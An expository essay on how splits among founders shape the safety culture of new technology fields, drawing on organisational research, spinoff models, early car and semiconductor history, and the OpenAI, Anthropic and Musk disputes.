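# How splits among founders shape the safety culture of new technology fields

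## What a founder split is and what safety culture means

A new technology often starts with a small group of people who know one another, and such groups often fall out. Some members leave to start a rival organisation, and many say they left because the old one had grown careless or strayed from its purpose. The effect on the technology's safety is hard to predict, because a split may create a more careful organisation but also take the most cautious people out of the old one and add a competitor to the field.

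### Founder splits and breakaways

A founder split is a lasting division among the people who started an organisation or a field, after which some of them work separately. If those who leave start a new organisation in the same field, the new one is a breakaway and the one they left is its parent. Dyck and Starke (1999), in *The formation of breakaway organizations*, use "breakaway" in nearly the same sense, for an organisation formed by a group that left another.

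A split can happen without a breakaway. In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, the organisational psychologist Schein (1983) described a manufacturing company whose five founders agreed about the product and the core mission. After a few years they discovered that they had very different ideas about how to build an organisation. The group split up, and one founder kept control of the company. This was not a mission dispute, which is a disagreement about what the work is for or how much risk it may carry. Founders also fall out over money, credit and control, and a founder who leaves for several of these reasons can choose which one to mention in public.

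Most departures are smaller events than a founder split. When an engineer resigns, even in protest, and then retires or moves to another industry, the founding group stays whole and nobody starts doing the same work elsewhere. A founder who resigns alone and joins an existing competitor is harder to classify, because the founders have divided but the number of organisations stays the same.

A government or company sometimes sets up two teams to get rival designs or to have one check the other. This looks like a founder split from the outside, but somebody still has authority over both teams and can make them share results or follow the same rule. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two US nuclear weapons laboratories, are a mixed case because a dissenting Los Alamos physicist campaigned for Livermore and the government then built it.

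In a business spin-off, the parent decides to separate. In *Cutting the Cord*, Wiedner and Mantere (2019) studied such separations in the English National Health Service. There, the aim was to create autonomous organisations that still depended on one another. They found that an effective separation depended on mutual respect between the parties. People who leave after a quarrel may have neither that respect nor continuing ties, so research on orderly spin-offs is a weak guide to what happens after a founder split.

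Founders of a field need not share an employer. Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who developed the techniques of recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, ran separate laboratories at two universities. A shared understanding of which experiments are acceptable and how people may use the results holds such a group together. If that understanding breaks down and some of them go their own way, the field has had a founder split, even though there was no parent organisation to resign from. The wider definition also includes people who helped to start the field but joined an organisation later, and they can break away as easily as the organisation's original founders.

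### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, whose experts advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in its report on the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. It expanded on the term in 1988. Other people began using the term without agreeing on what it meant. The group then defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists usually cite as INSAG-4.

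On that definition, safety culture consists of the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that ensure nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as "an overriding priority". This covers structure as well as attitude. Attention should also match the size of the problem, so an organisation that focuses on trivial hazards and gives too little attention to a grave one has a poor safety culture, however much time it spends on safety.

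The group divided safety culture into a framework that managers supply and the response of staff to it. The framework includes a written policy that puts safety above production and schedules when they conflict, clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste, and, in large organisations, an internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior managers. The response of staff includes a questioning attitude and a sense of personal accountability, because good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. The group expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself. A founder can also claim to have a strong safety culture already, whether or not it is true.

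The 1991 definition covered only nuclear plants. By 2016 the agency had widened it to cover issues of "protection and safety". ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), an entry in a radiological protection glossary, contains this later wording. Even in 1991 the group counted designers, regulators and the wider community of scientists and engineers among the people on whom a plant's safety depends, so the term can reasonably be applied to a whole field. In this broader sense, safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention people give to risk in their daily work.

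Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, still called safety culture a contentious concept after almost three decades of promotion and debate. The sociologist Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, criticized the concept more severely, arguing that talk of safety culture mostly serves to shift responsibility. People who use the term tend to measure it through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often the lowest-ranking workers, who have the least authority. After an accident, those workers' attitudes get the blame, and the people who set the budget and the schedule are left out of the explanation. Talk of safety culture also makes dangerous technologies sound manageable, so people hardly discuss using them less or giving them up. Silbey concluded that culture grows out of conflict among people with unequal power and different interests, and that managers cannot install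 it to prevent accidents.

The charge fits the 1991 report only in part. The report opens by tracing nearly every problem at a nuclear plant to human error, and it singles out the conduct of individuals as especially important. But its list of duties starts with governments and senior managers and gets to control-room staff much later. The charge applies more to companies that adopt the vocabulary of safety culture but leave out the duties of the people at the top.

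Founders who break away may say that their better safety culture makes a hazardous technology acceptable in their hands. Silbey distrusts this use of the idea. Silbey also thought that rival centres of power inside an organisation can make its technology safer. If that is right, a parent organisation that loses its dissenters loses a safeguard that written policy cannot replace.

### Rules, practice and results

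After a founder split, safety culture, standards, practice and outcomes can each improve or decline, and people on both sides tend to point to whichever has moved in their favour. A safety standard is a written rule or threshold, which people may or may not follow. Practice is what they do from day to day. Safety outcomes are the accidents, defects and breaches that result, or their absence.

Suppose a laboratory that required one person's approval for a hazardous experiment now requires two. Its standard is higher. Then a rival announces a faster timetable, and the second approver, short of time, starts signing forms without reading them. The first approver, relying on the second to catch mistakes, also reads less carefully. Practice is now worse than it was under the weaker standard. New staff learn that a signature is a formality, so the culture declines too, though there may still be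 no accident.

Schein saw the same gap in real companies. Three founders he studied closely were obsessed with product quality and stressed it in all their official messages, but they had trouble seeing that some of their own demands on managers forced compromises that undermined it. An outsider who read only those messages would have thought quality was a clear priority.

When accidents are rare, safety records are slow to correct such impressions. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 1% chance. The careless laboratory has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and the careful one about 90%. An accident-free decade is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the careful laboratory, so it is weak evidence that a laboratory is careful. Research on the link between culture and accidents is also limited.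 Bisbey et al. (2019), in *Safety Culture*, described a disjointed literature that gives only a limited understanding of how safety culture affects safety outcomes. Evidence that a breakaway has a better culture than its parent is useful, but it does not show that accidents have become less likely.

The effect of a split also depends on whose safety culture is measured. Suppose a field has three organisations, each of which spends 10% of its staff time on safety, a crude measure of safety culture. One of them splits, and the breakaway spends 20% while the parent, having lost its most cautious people, falls to 4%. The highest share in the field has then doubled from 10% to 20%, the average across the four organisations has risen from 10% to 11%, and the lowest has fallen from 10% to 4%.

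Which of these figures matters depends on how the technology does harm. If harms are many and small, as with ordinary product defects, roughly the average matters most, weighted by how much each organisation produces. If one accident anywhere could hurt everybody, most of the danger comes from the least careful organisation, and the others' care does little to reduce it. The strictest organisation matters most if the others copy it or if regulators turn its habits into law. A founder who says that a split raised the field's standards and a critic who says that it made the field more dangerous can therefore both be right.

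### How founders' habits last

All this matters more if an organisation's beginnings have a lasting influence, and Schein argued that they do, at least while the founder is strong-minded and the company does well. He defined an organisation's culture as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed in dealing with its problems, and that has worked well enough for members to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to see things. These assumptions underlie both the behaviour a visitor can observe and the values a founder writes in a charter, and in time people stop noticing them.

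A group's culture starts with assumptions that its founder brings from earlier experience and gets the group to try. If they seem to work, the group keeps them. A new group therefore has no culture of its own until it has come through some crises together, and a breakaway group in its first month has only the assumptions its founders brought with them.

Schein listed ten ways in which founders pass on their assumptions, from formal statements of philosophy and the design of offices to the criteria for hiring, promoting and dismissing people. He thought the most powerful were the example leaders set, what they pay attention to and measure, and how they react to critical events. One founder, on holiday, telephoned the office at a set time every day and asked for details. Another lost his temper in public with any manager who overran a budget without warning, whatever the excuse, and managers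 learned that he would forgive poor results but not a failure to see them coming. Schein did not rank charters and creeds among the strongest influences. This suggests that, for a company that began in a dispute over safety, the founding documents are a weaker guide to its culture than what its leaders did the first time a safety problem threatened a deadline.

Schein also gave a reason to think that founders can protect safety in ways later managers cannot. Owners have a secure position, so they can insist on choices that are inefficient in the short run. Hired managers have to justify such choices, and they often arrive with instructions to make the company more efficient. Schein doubted that the founding assumptions always survive the handover, but they can also survive too long. In one of the companies, engineers who had guessed correctly what the first customers wanted kept trusting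 their guesses after the market changed, and parts of the company could not take in the complaints. Founders who were once right about a risk could leave behind a similar inability to take in warnings.

Schein's evidence comes from observing a dozen or more entrepreneurs over several decades as a consultant, with no comparison group. One of them built several firms but influenced them so little that their cultures varied with whoever was in charge, which shows that founders do not always shape their firms' cultures.

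The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested the idea on a larger scale. Its researchers interviewed founders and chief executives of young Silicon Valley technology companies and asked the founders what organisational model they had in mind at the start. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reported that, in the first 100 companies studied, the founder's model shaped which personnel policies a company later adopted and when, and how soon it hired its first full-time personnel manager.

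Ten years later, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) drew on a larger sample and a longer record. The chief executives of 186 companies had agreed to take part. Each company was no more than ten years old when sampled and had at least ten employees. The founders' answers varied along three lines: what would attach employees to the company, what it would hire for, and how it would control the work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five accounted for most of the clear cases.

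| Founding model | What attaches employees | What the company hires for | How it controls work | Founders, out of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and shared culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Cultural fit | Peers and shared culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
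| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 |
| Mixed or other | | | | 70 |

In 94 of the 156 companies, or 60%, the chief executive at the time of sampling fell into the same category as the founder. Hannan and colleagues elsewhere put the share that had changed at 49%, probably because that count includes shifts within the mixed group. The agreement is partly due to the size of the mixed category. Among the 86 founders with one of the five definite models, 46, or just over half, had a chief executive who shared it. Founders' models therefore often persisted, even in an industry known for turnover, but their persistence was far from certain.

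The researchers then followed 154 companies until June 2001, and 28 of them failed. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure, after adjustment for industry, revenue, venture funding and market conditions. Replacing the chief executive with an outsider while keeping the model made no appreciable difference to survival. Among the 42 companies that went public after sampling, those that had changed model grew more slowly in market value, by about 3 to 5% a month. Changing the model had no clear effect on whether a company went public.

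Part of this link may exist because companies already in trouble were more likely to change. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who summarised the work for Stanford's business school, that companies often changed how they managed employees to cut costs. Hannan and his colleagues looked for a hidden common cause and did not find one, but 28 failures are too few to support fine distinctions, and the founders were describing their original intentions from memory.

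The Stanford study measured employment, not safety. Still, the third dimension of its typology, how an organisation controls its work, is close to the framework that the nuclear advisory group had in mind. Among companies with a definite model, the most common change was from engineering to bureaucracy, made by 12 of the 49 that began with the engineering model. A laboratory that starts out trusting colleagues to catch one another's mistakes and later wants formal checks would be making much the same change. If the Stanford result carries over, that change is risky for the organisation, so it is much easier to begin with careful habits than to add them later. Careless habits would also be hard to change.

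Founders who leave another organisation are also influenced by their opinion of the place they left. In *How Emerging Organizations Take Form*, Perkmann and Spicer (2014) traced the early years of Indymedia London, an activist news website, through the complete record of its online message boards from 2000 to 2006. Its members took their basic model, open publishing by anyone, from projects in which the founders had already worked. They borrowed extra methods from organisations whose values they shared, such as open-source software projects. They also repeatedly contrasted themselves with commercial news media, political parties and large charities, which they rejected. Perkmann and Spicer call this "differentiating", and found that it strengthened members' commitment to the features that set them apart.

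This is a single case, and Indymedia was rejecting kinds of organisation rather than a particular parent. If breakaways behave the same way, though, they would probably copy much of the parent, because it is the model their founders know best, and differ sharply on whatever the quarrel was about. A company founded after a quarrel over safety would then be unusually stubborn about its safety rules, and might copy the parent's other habits without noticing, including risky ones. Stubbornness can also keep a group from adopting useful safeguards. When neo-Nazi groups posted anti-Semitic material on Indymedia's open newswire, members hid the posts from the public page but would not add an editorial process, the safeguard that the newspapers they despised relied on.

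## Why founding groups divide

How a breakaway group differs from its parent depends on what they quarreled about, and the two sides often disagree about that too. *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996) examined 11 self-governing congregations where conflict drove some members to leave and found a new one. Governance and doctrine were the main causes. Members who left were more likely to see the conflict as one over doctrine, while those who stayed were more likely to see it as one over authority. Both sides could be sincere, because people who think their leaders are teaching falsehoods care most about the falsehoods, while the leaders care most about whether a faction may overrule them.

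An account from one side of a split therefore needs checking against the other side's account and against records written before anyone left. It also helps to know how such conflicts usually develop, and why colleagues who respect one another sometimes cannot settle them by talking.

### From disagreement to exit

Dyck and Starke used two sets of interviews to work out how a split usually unfolds. The first set covered 11 organisations that a group had left. In these, the conflict passed through six stages, and a particular kind of event moved people from each stage to the next. The table illustrates the stages with an invented laboratory.

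| Stage | Event that ends it | In the invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Relative harmony | Somebody introduces a conflicting idea | A manager proposes selling access to a system built for research |
| Idea development | The idea gains legitimacy | The board approves a trial |
| Change | Alarm | Sales begin, and researchers notice that a customer's deadline has shortened their safety tests |
| Resistance | Views polarise | The researchers ask for a delay, a director calls them disloyal, and colleagues take sides |
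| Intense conflict | Justification | The dissenters decide that they have tried everything and that leaving is right |
| Exit | | They resign together |

The second set covered three organisations that had avoided a group exit. In these, a harmonising event occurred instead of a polarising one, and the conflict ended in what Dyck and Starke call dissonant harmony, where members still disagreed but stayed together.

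The two paths separate only after people have become alarmed and started to resist. On this evidence, the content of the disagreement does not determine whether a group leaves, and much depends on how leaders respond once people object openly. Schenck (2016), in *Seminary PL30*, summarised Bob Whitesel's nearly identical scheme for churches, in which resistance is also the decisive stage. The accompanying advice is to change things slowly, build consensus and expect opposition from the start.

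Fourteen organisations is a small sample, and people who have been through a split already know how it ended. In hindsight, an angry meeting they would otherwise have forgotten can seem like the moment that made leaving inevitable. The sequence is more useful as a list of things to look for in a particular case than for predicting which disagreements will end with people leaving.

*From fault line to group fission* (Hart and Van Vugt, 2006) examined who leaves with whom when a group splits, using a scenario study and two laboratory experiments with small task groups. After a conflict, the groups tended to split along the boundaries of existing subgroups. If founding teams behave like this, people leave together partly because they already worked closely together, and the number who leave overstates how many reached the same judgement independently.

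### Leaving because of a different judgement

Economists have tried to explain why talking fails. They use the term "spinoff" for a firm started by employees of an existing firm in the same industry, usually without the parent's agreement. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) gathered the histories of leading spinoffs in cars, semiconductors and lasers, then built a mathematical model to fit them.

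Olds Motor Works, an early car maker, shows the pattern. To pay for the firm's move into cars, Ransom Olds gave control of it to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience. Olds then clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and whether to improve the manufacturing process to reduce defects. The Smiths forced Olds out in 1904, when the firm was at its peak, and he founded a rival, Reo. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer also left, after the Smiths withdrew support at the last minute for a car the two had proposed.

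Gordon Moore was on both sides of such a quarrel. As head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, he did not see the full potential of the integrated circuit, and two groups of colleagues left to pursue it elsewhere. In 1968, frustrated by Fairchild's distant owner and the company's failure to turn new products into sales, Moore left too and founded Intel with Robert Noyce.

*Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), an earlier version of the work, attributes nine of 13 breakaways that produced leading car makes to disagreements over what to build or how to run the firm. But these histories cover the breakaways that did well, and they rely partly on the founders' own testimony. If the congregations are any guide, people who leave tend to remember the split as a dispute over ideas.

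In the model, a firm has to choose a strategy, *x*, without knowing the best one, *θ*. The firm's value is *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so it falls faster the further *x* is from *θ*. Several managers each receive noisy evidence about *θ* and honestly tell the others what it suggests. The firm then adopts an average of their opinions, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose own estimate differs from the firm's choice by *Δ* believes the firm is losing *Δ*² in value by not following that estimate. Starting a new firm costs *k*, so the manager leaves once *Δ*² is at least *k*.

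Managers who share their evidence and know how good one another's evidence is should end up agreeing. To explain why some disagree, Klepper and Thompson assume that in some firms one manager has better evidence than the rest, and that the others cannot tell. The others weigh all the evidence equally, while the better-informed manager gives the better evidence more weight. Klepper and Thompson drew this assumption from the case histories, in which many decision makers lacked the background to judge a new idea.

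Suppose five managers have equal influence over a firm. Four have evidence that points to 0 on some scale, and the fifth has evidence that points to 10. The four weigh all the evidence equally and settle on 2. The fifth, whose evidence is twice as precise, counts it double and settles on about 3.3. The firm averages their views and chooses about 2.3. The gap between that choice and the fifth manager's view is a little over 1, and its square is about 1.1. If starting a new firm costs 1.5, in the same units as the firm's value, the fifth manager stays because the squared gap is smaller. Then a new owner takes over and stops listening to the fifth manager. The firm now chooses 2, the gap grows to 1.3 and its square to nearly 1.8, and the manager leaves even though nobody's opinion has changed.

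Several predictions follow.

- **Age.** A breakaway is unlikely while the firm is very young, because there is not yet much evidence to disagree about. It becomes unlikely again later, because with enough evidence everybody gets close to the right answer. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms the rate did rise until firms were about 14 years old and then fell, though it did not in disk drives or tyres.
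- **Changes of control.** Exits should bunch around a takeover or the arrival of an outside chief executive, as in the example above. Klepper and Thompson found this in several industries, most clearly when the new owner came from another industry.
- **Quality of the parent.** Good firms should produce more breakaways over their lifetimes, since only a firm with an unusually well-informed manager can lose one this way. Just before the split, though, the parent should be doing worse than similar firms, because some of its managers must have been misled.
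- **Quality of the breakaway.** Breakaways should do better than other new firms, and the best should come from the best parents. The first half of this held in most of the industries studied, and the second in all but lasers, with mixed evidence for disk drives.

The model also implies that a manager who makes all the decisions never leaves, however unusual his or her views. In the model, managers leave only when they disagree with the firm's strategy and lack influence over it. Klepper and Thompson saw the same connection in the histories, where some disagreements over technical ideas turned into fights for control of the parent firm.

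The model needs care when applied to safety because it assumes that whoever leaves is better informed. Klepper and Thompson concede that the success of dissidents' firms is "virtually built into the model". Other models, including earlier ones of their own, produce the same departures by assuming that people put too much weight on their own evidence. A founder who resigns because they are sure a company is being reckless may be better informed or merely overconfident, and the resignation looks the same either way. The model also assumes that managers share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. It therefore covers a dispute over how dangerous a technology is, but not one over how much danger is worth accepting, which more evidence might never settle.

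Thompson and Chen (2011) pointed out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that people have often left an employer to continue work it was abandoning, rather than to pursue a new idea. In their model, a management team that uses one technology considers switching to another whose value is unknown. Some managers leave because the firm will not switch, and others leave because it does, paying to start a new firm so that they can keep using the old technology. The histories that Klepper and Thompson collected include examples. When Xerox dropped helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, employees left and kept making them. After General Motors ousted William Durant, he built Chevrolet around a small car, continuing work that the company's bankers had stopped.

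Many founders who leave over a mission say they are the ones who kept to the original purpose. This claim is easiest to check when the purpose was specific. Anyone could see whether Xerox still made the lasers, but it is much harder to establish whether a company still aims to benefit humanity.

*Jewels in the crown*, a study of why employees leave to start rival firms and how they choose their partners, criticises nearly all theories of such departures for assuming that the employee exploits a project developed inside the parent firm. The criticism matters for mission disputes because the people who leave may have no particular product in mind.

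### The departure from OpenAI that produced Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it built GPT-3, then an unusually large and capable language model, started selling access to it and granted Microsoft an exclusive licence. At the end of that year Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy. They started Anthropic in 2021.

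OpenAI's friendly announcement of the departures in December 2020 said the new project would probably focus less on product development and more on research. This suggests a difference over direction. The announcement is useful evidence because OpenAI wrote it at the time of the exit, though a polite notice may leave out a great deal.

The founders have since given fuller accounts. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, Dario Amodei said that after building GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this would not be enough without work on alignment, meaning work to make a system's aims and behaviour match what people want. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because it disliked selling the technology, and pointed out that he had worked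 on GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it. He said the issue was how a company went about such things, and that it was more productive to leave and pursue one's own vision with trusted people than to argue with someone else's. In 2025 Amodei put more weight on trust, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must have sincere motives.

Reports from 2021 gave a more commercial cause. In May, the *Financial Times* wrote that the split had followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. This account is close to the founders' version, because Amodei's denial concerned only the deal itself and the principle of selling. Someone can accept an investor and still object to what the company does next.

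In 2026 Keach Hagey, a journalist and biographer of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a harsher account, describing personal slights and power struggles. Her account is the most at odds with the founders' public statements. People who stay after a split tend to give this kind of account, which is a reason to compare it with other evidence but not to dismiss it.

All three explanations fit the stages that Dyck and Starke found. The conflicting idea was some version of how to sell powerful models. The subsidiary and the investment made it legitimate, and the launch of GPT-3 as a product was the change. Slights and struggles over position belong later in the sequence, when views polarise and former allies look for reasons to leave. Hagey's reporting could therefore be accurate about the last months, and the founders accurate about what started the trouble. Ambition could also have come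 first and the principle followed. Choosing between these possibilities depends on the order of events, but the participants gave most of their accounts years afterwards.

The disagreement model partly fits Anthropic's split from OpenAI. OpenAI was five years old, among the leaders of its field, and had recently taken on Microsoft as a powerful outside backer. But Microsoft did not acquire OpenAI, so the researchers' influence changed less abruptly than it would have in a takeover. The model also predicts that the parent will be in decline when a split happens, and OpenAI was not visibly declining. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked together on GPT-3, which is consistent with the experiments on existing subgroups.

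The fit with Thompson and Chen is weaker. The leavers wanted to keep research ahead of products, which resembles keeping to an old course, but they did not return to the non-profit form. They set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

The model suggests that a power struggle is not evidence of whether founders left for safety or for power, because either motive could cause one. Researchers who thought the company was heading for a dangerous course would want more say over it and would resent those who denied it to them, as would researchers who simply wanted to be in charge. It is more informative to ask what would have kept them. The dispute was about the mission if they would have stayed under the same managers in return for a different policy, and about control if they would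 have stayed under the same policy in return for the top jobs.

### Elon Musk's break with OpenAI

Musk's quarrel with the other founders came earlier and is better documented because it ended in court. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) traces it to 2017, when the founders concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, and the others refused. He left the board in 2018, having given $38 million over several years.

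Emails used as exhibits in the case show how closely purpose and control were connected. In September 2017 Musk expected to control the planned company at first, though he said this would soon change. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to him that the proposed structure could leave Musk with absolute control over the most advanced AI, which was the danger OpenAI existed to prevent. Musk replied that the others should either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay.

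In the same exchange, each side was defending both the mission and its own position. When Musk left the board the following February, OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest as Tesla, his car company, did more work on AI. The announcement did not mention the fight over control. Weeks earlier, Musk had endorsed and passed along a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla.

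Musk started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had breached a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding purpose and then profited from it. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, had attached no conditions to his donations and was trying to damage a competitor. Musk asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company.

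In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

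The judgment therefore supports neither side's account of why they parted. A second suit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, doesn't support either account. A federal judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

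### Telling a mission dispute from a quarrel over control

Objections that people recorded before they left are the best evidence of why a founding group split, especially if they named a decision the writer wanted reversed and the writer had nothing to gain from them. Musk's demand that OpenAI stay a non-profit is on record, but it is weaker evidence because it came after the others had resisted his control of the for-profit version.

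Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how machine-learning systems could cause accidents. The paper shows that they were concerned about safety well before any quarrel at OpenAI and did not invent the concern when they left. It does not show that they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI, also co-wrote it, and he stayed there until 2024. Memos or emails from 2019 and 2020, together with the leaders' replies, would be better evidence about the split than any interview since.

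It is hard to judge how strongly founders disagreed from what they gave up to leave. Someone who resigns a senior post and forfeits shares to start again with nothing has shown that the disagreement was serious. But in the model, the lower the cost of starting a firm, *k*, the smaller the disagreement that will drive someone out. Anthropic's founders left a leading laboratory for a company with no product, but within months they had raised $124 million. Musk could pay for a laboratory himself. When investors compete to fund well-known researchers, a resignation is weaker evidence of strong conviction than in a field where money is scarce. The fortunes founders later make are also a poor guide to their conviction, since they could not count on that money when they left.

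The new organisation's first years are a better test of the stated reason, because they show what the founders did once they had the control they had lacked. If they complained that products were crowding out safety research, they should have delayed a product even when releasing it would have benefited them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Although this is the company's own account, the delay is on record, since Claude came out in March 2023, some months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown how large the demand was. But like OpenAI, which its founders had left, Anthropic trained larger and larger models and sold access to them.

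The evidence from Musk's company, xAI, is also mixed. Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI of abandoning its commitment to open sourcing and safety, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that xAI was a for-profit company. In March 2024, xAI did publish the weights of its first model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But Musk had first sued a few weeks earlier, so an example of openness was also useful to his case.

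Early conduct may not last. In the 11 congregations, the breakaways prospered at first while their parents struggled, but their performance converged over time. Although this finding concerns performance and not doctrine directly, it suggests judging a founder's motives by the early years, when the quarrel is fresh and the organisation has fewer commitments, and judging the organisation's present safety culture separately.

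Mixed motives are to be expected. Klepper and Thompson wrote that there is "surely no single motive" for breakaways, and they gave two causes each for four of the 13 leading Silicon Valley semiconductor breakaways they listed. Charles Sporck left Fairchild to run National Semiconductor partly because of meagre stock options and partly because of conflict with a parent company that did not understand the business. People who object to a policy usually also object to whoever made it, and after months of argument they may not be able to separate the two objections.

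Evidence that a founder wanted a bigger job or disliked a colleague does not show that the founder's safety objection was a pretext, and even a pretext can be correct. Nor does a founder's sincerity make the objection sound or the new organisation safe. Ransom Olds and the Smiths were fighting over a company, but their ambitions are not evidence of whether its cars had too many defects.

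## Whether a split adds a competing developer

When Ransom Olds left Olds Motor Works in 1904 and founded Reo, the car industry gained a company. In 1908 General Motors bought Olds Motor Works, so the number of independent car makers fell by one. Whether the split had still added a competitor by then depends on why the owners sold. If General Motors would have bought the company anyway, the split had added one, because without it no independent company would have descended from Olds's business. If the owners sold only because Olds and other leading people had left, the split had replaced one car maker with another.

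### Net entry

The net entry from a split is the number of competing developers in a field on a given date minus the number there would have been if the founders had stayed together. Nobody can observe that second number, so any figure for net entry is partly a guess. Counting new organisations avoids the guess but usually gives too high a figure.

Suppose a field has three developers, and five groups leave them over ten years.

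- Group A had raised money for its own company before anybody quarrelled.
- Group B takes most of the engineers with it, and its parent gives up.
- Group C runs out of money in its second year.
- Group D makes a testing tool and sells it to the other developers.
- Group E makes the same product as its parent, and both companies do well.

Five new organisations have appeared. After ten years the field has five competing developers: two of the original three, and the companies of groups A, B and E. Without the quarrels it would have had four, because A's company would have existed anyway, so the quarrels added one competing developer.

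A split can also reduce the number of developers, as group B's would have if its company had failed after ruining its parent. The number depends on when developers are counted. A count at the end of the decade misses group C, which competed for nearly two years. If a technology is most dangerous during a short period, a company that lasts two years could still do a lot of harm.

### Breakaway car makers

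Historians have recorded nearly every company in the early American car industry. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, traced the origins of the 714 firms that entered by 1925. Of these, 142, or 20%, were breakaways, meaning that a founder had worked for another car maker. Another 224 came from other businesses, often carriages, bicycles or engines, and the remaining 348 were new firms whose founders had neither background. Cabral and Wang (2010), in *Spin-offs*, put the breakaway share at 17.7% in a slightly different set of firms. Klepper and Thompson found that breakaways made up roughly a fifth of entrants in several other industries.

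So about four in five car makers did not come from someone leaving a rival. The figure of 142 also overstates how many came from splits, because Klepper's definition includes firms started by employees who left on good terms, and eight of the 142 appeared more than five years after the parent had closed.

Breakaways lasted longer than other new firms. Klepper estimated that their risk of closing in any year was 34% lower than that of firms whose founders had no relevant experience. Cabral and Wang compared them with all other entrants and found a smaller gap, with about 14.5% of breakaways and 17.8% of the rest closing each year. At those rates, only 21% of breakaways would survive ten years, against 14% of the others.

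Successful firms produced the most breakaways. Seven of the eight car makers with the most had made one of the leading makes of car. Only 96 car makers had any breakaways, and 68 of those had just one. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) attributed the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early firms and the many good companies that their former employees founded there. Around Detroit, nearly 27% of the breakaways from leading firms started with at least $300,000 in capital, compared with about 5% or fewer of the new firms without industry experience.

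Cabral and Wang also found that weaker firms, those that had never made a leading car, had a death rate of about 20% in an ordinary year and 37.5% in a year when a breakaway left them. They found no such increase for leading firms, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

People also leave companies that are already failing, so the increase among weaker firms does not show that departures caused the failures. Two carmakers illustrate the difference. Lozier made about 600 cars in the 1912 model year, then lost its top designer, Frederick Chandler, and several executives in 1913. It stopped production the next year, while Chandler's new company went on to reach 20,000 cars a year. At the Emerson Motor Company, by contrast, the courts were already pursuing promoters for stock fraud when two brothers who had helped found the company left in 1917. They set up the Campbell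 Motor Company to make the same car, but it was in receivership by May 1919.

To separate the two patterns, Cabral and Wang divided breakaways by whether they lasted more than a year. When the breakaway failed within a year, the parent's risk of closing rose sharply, as one would expect if everyone was leaving a hopeless business. When the breakaway lasted longer, the rise was much smaller and could have been due to chance. There were only about a dozen short-lived breakaways, but the pattern suggests that failing parents caused breakaways more often than breakaways caused parents to fail. If so, a split is most likely to add a competitor when the company is strong, because both sides can survive it.

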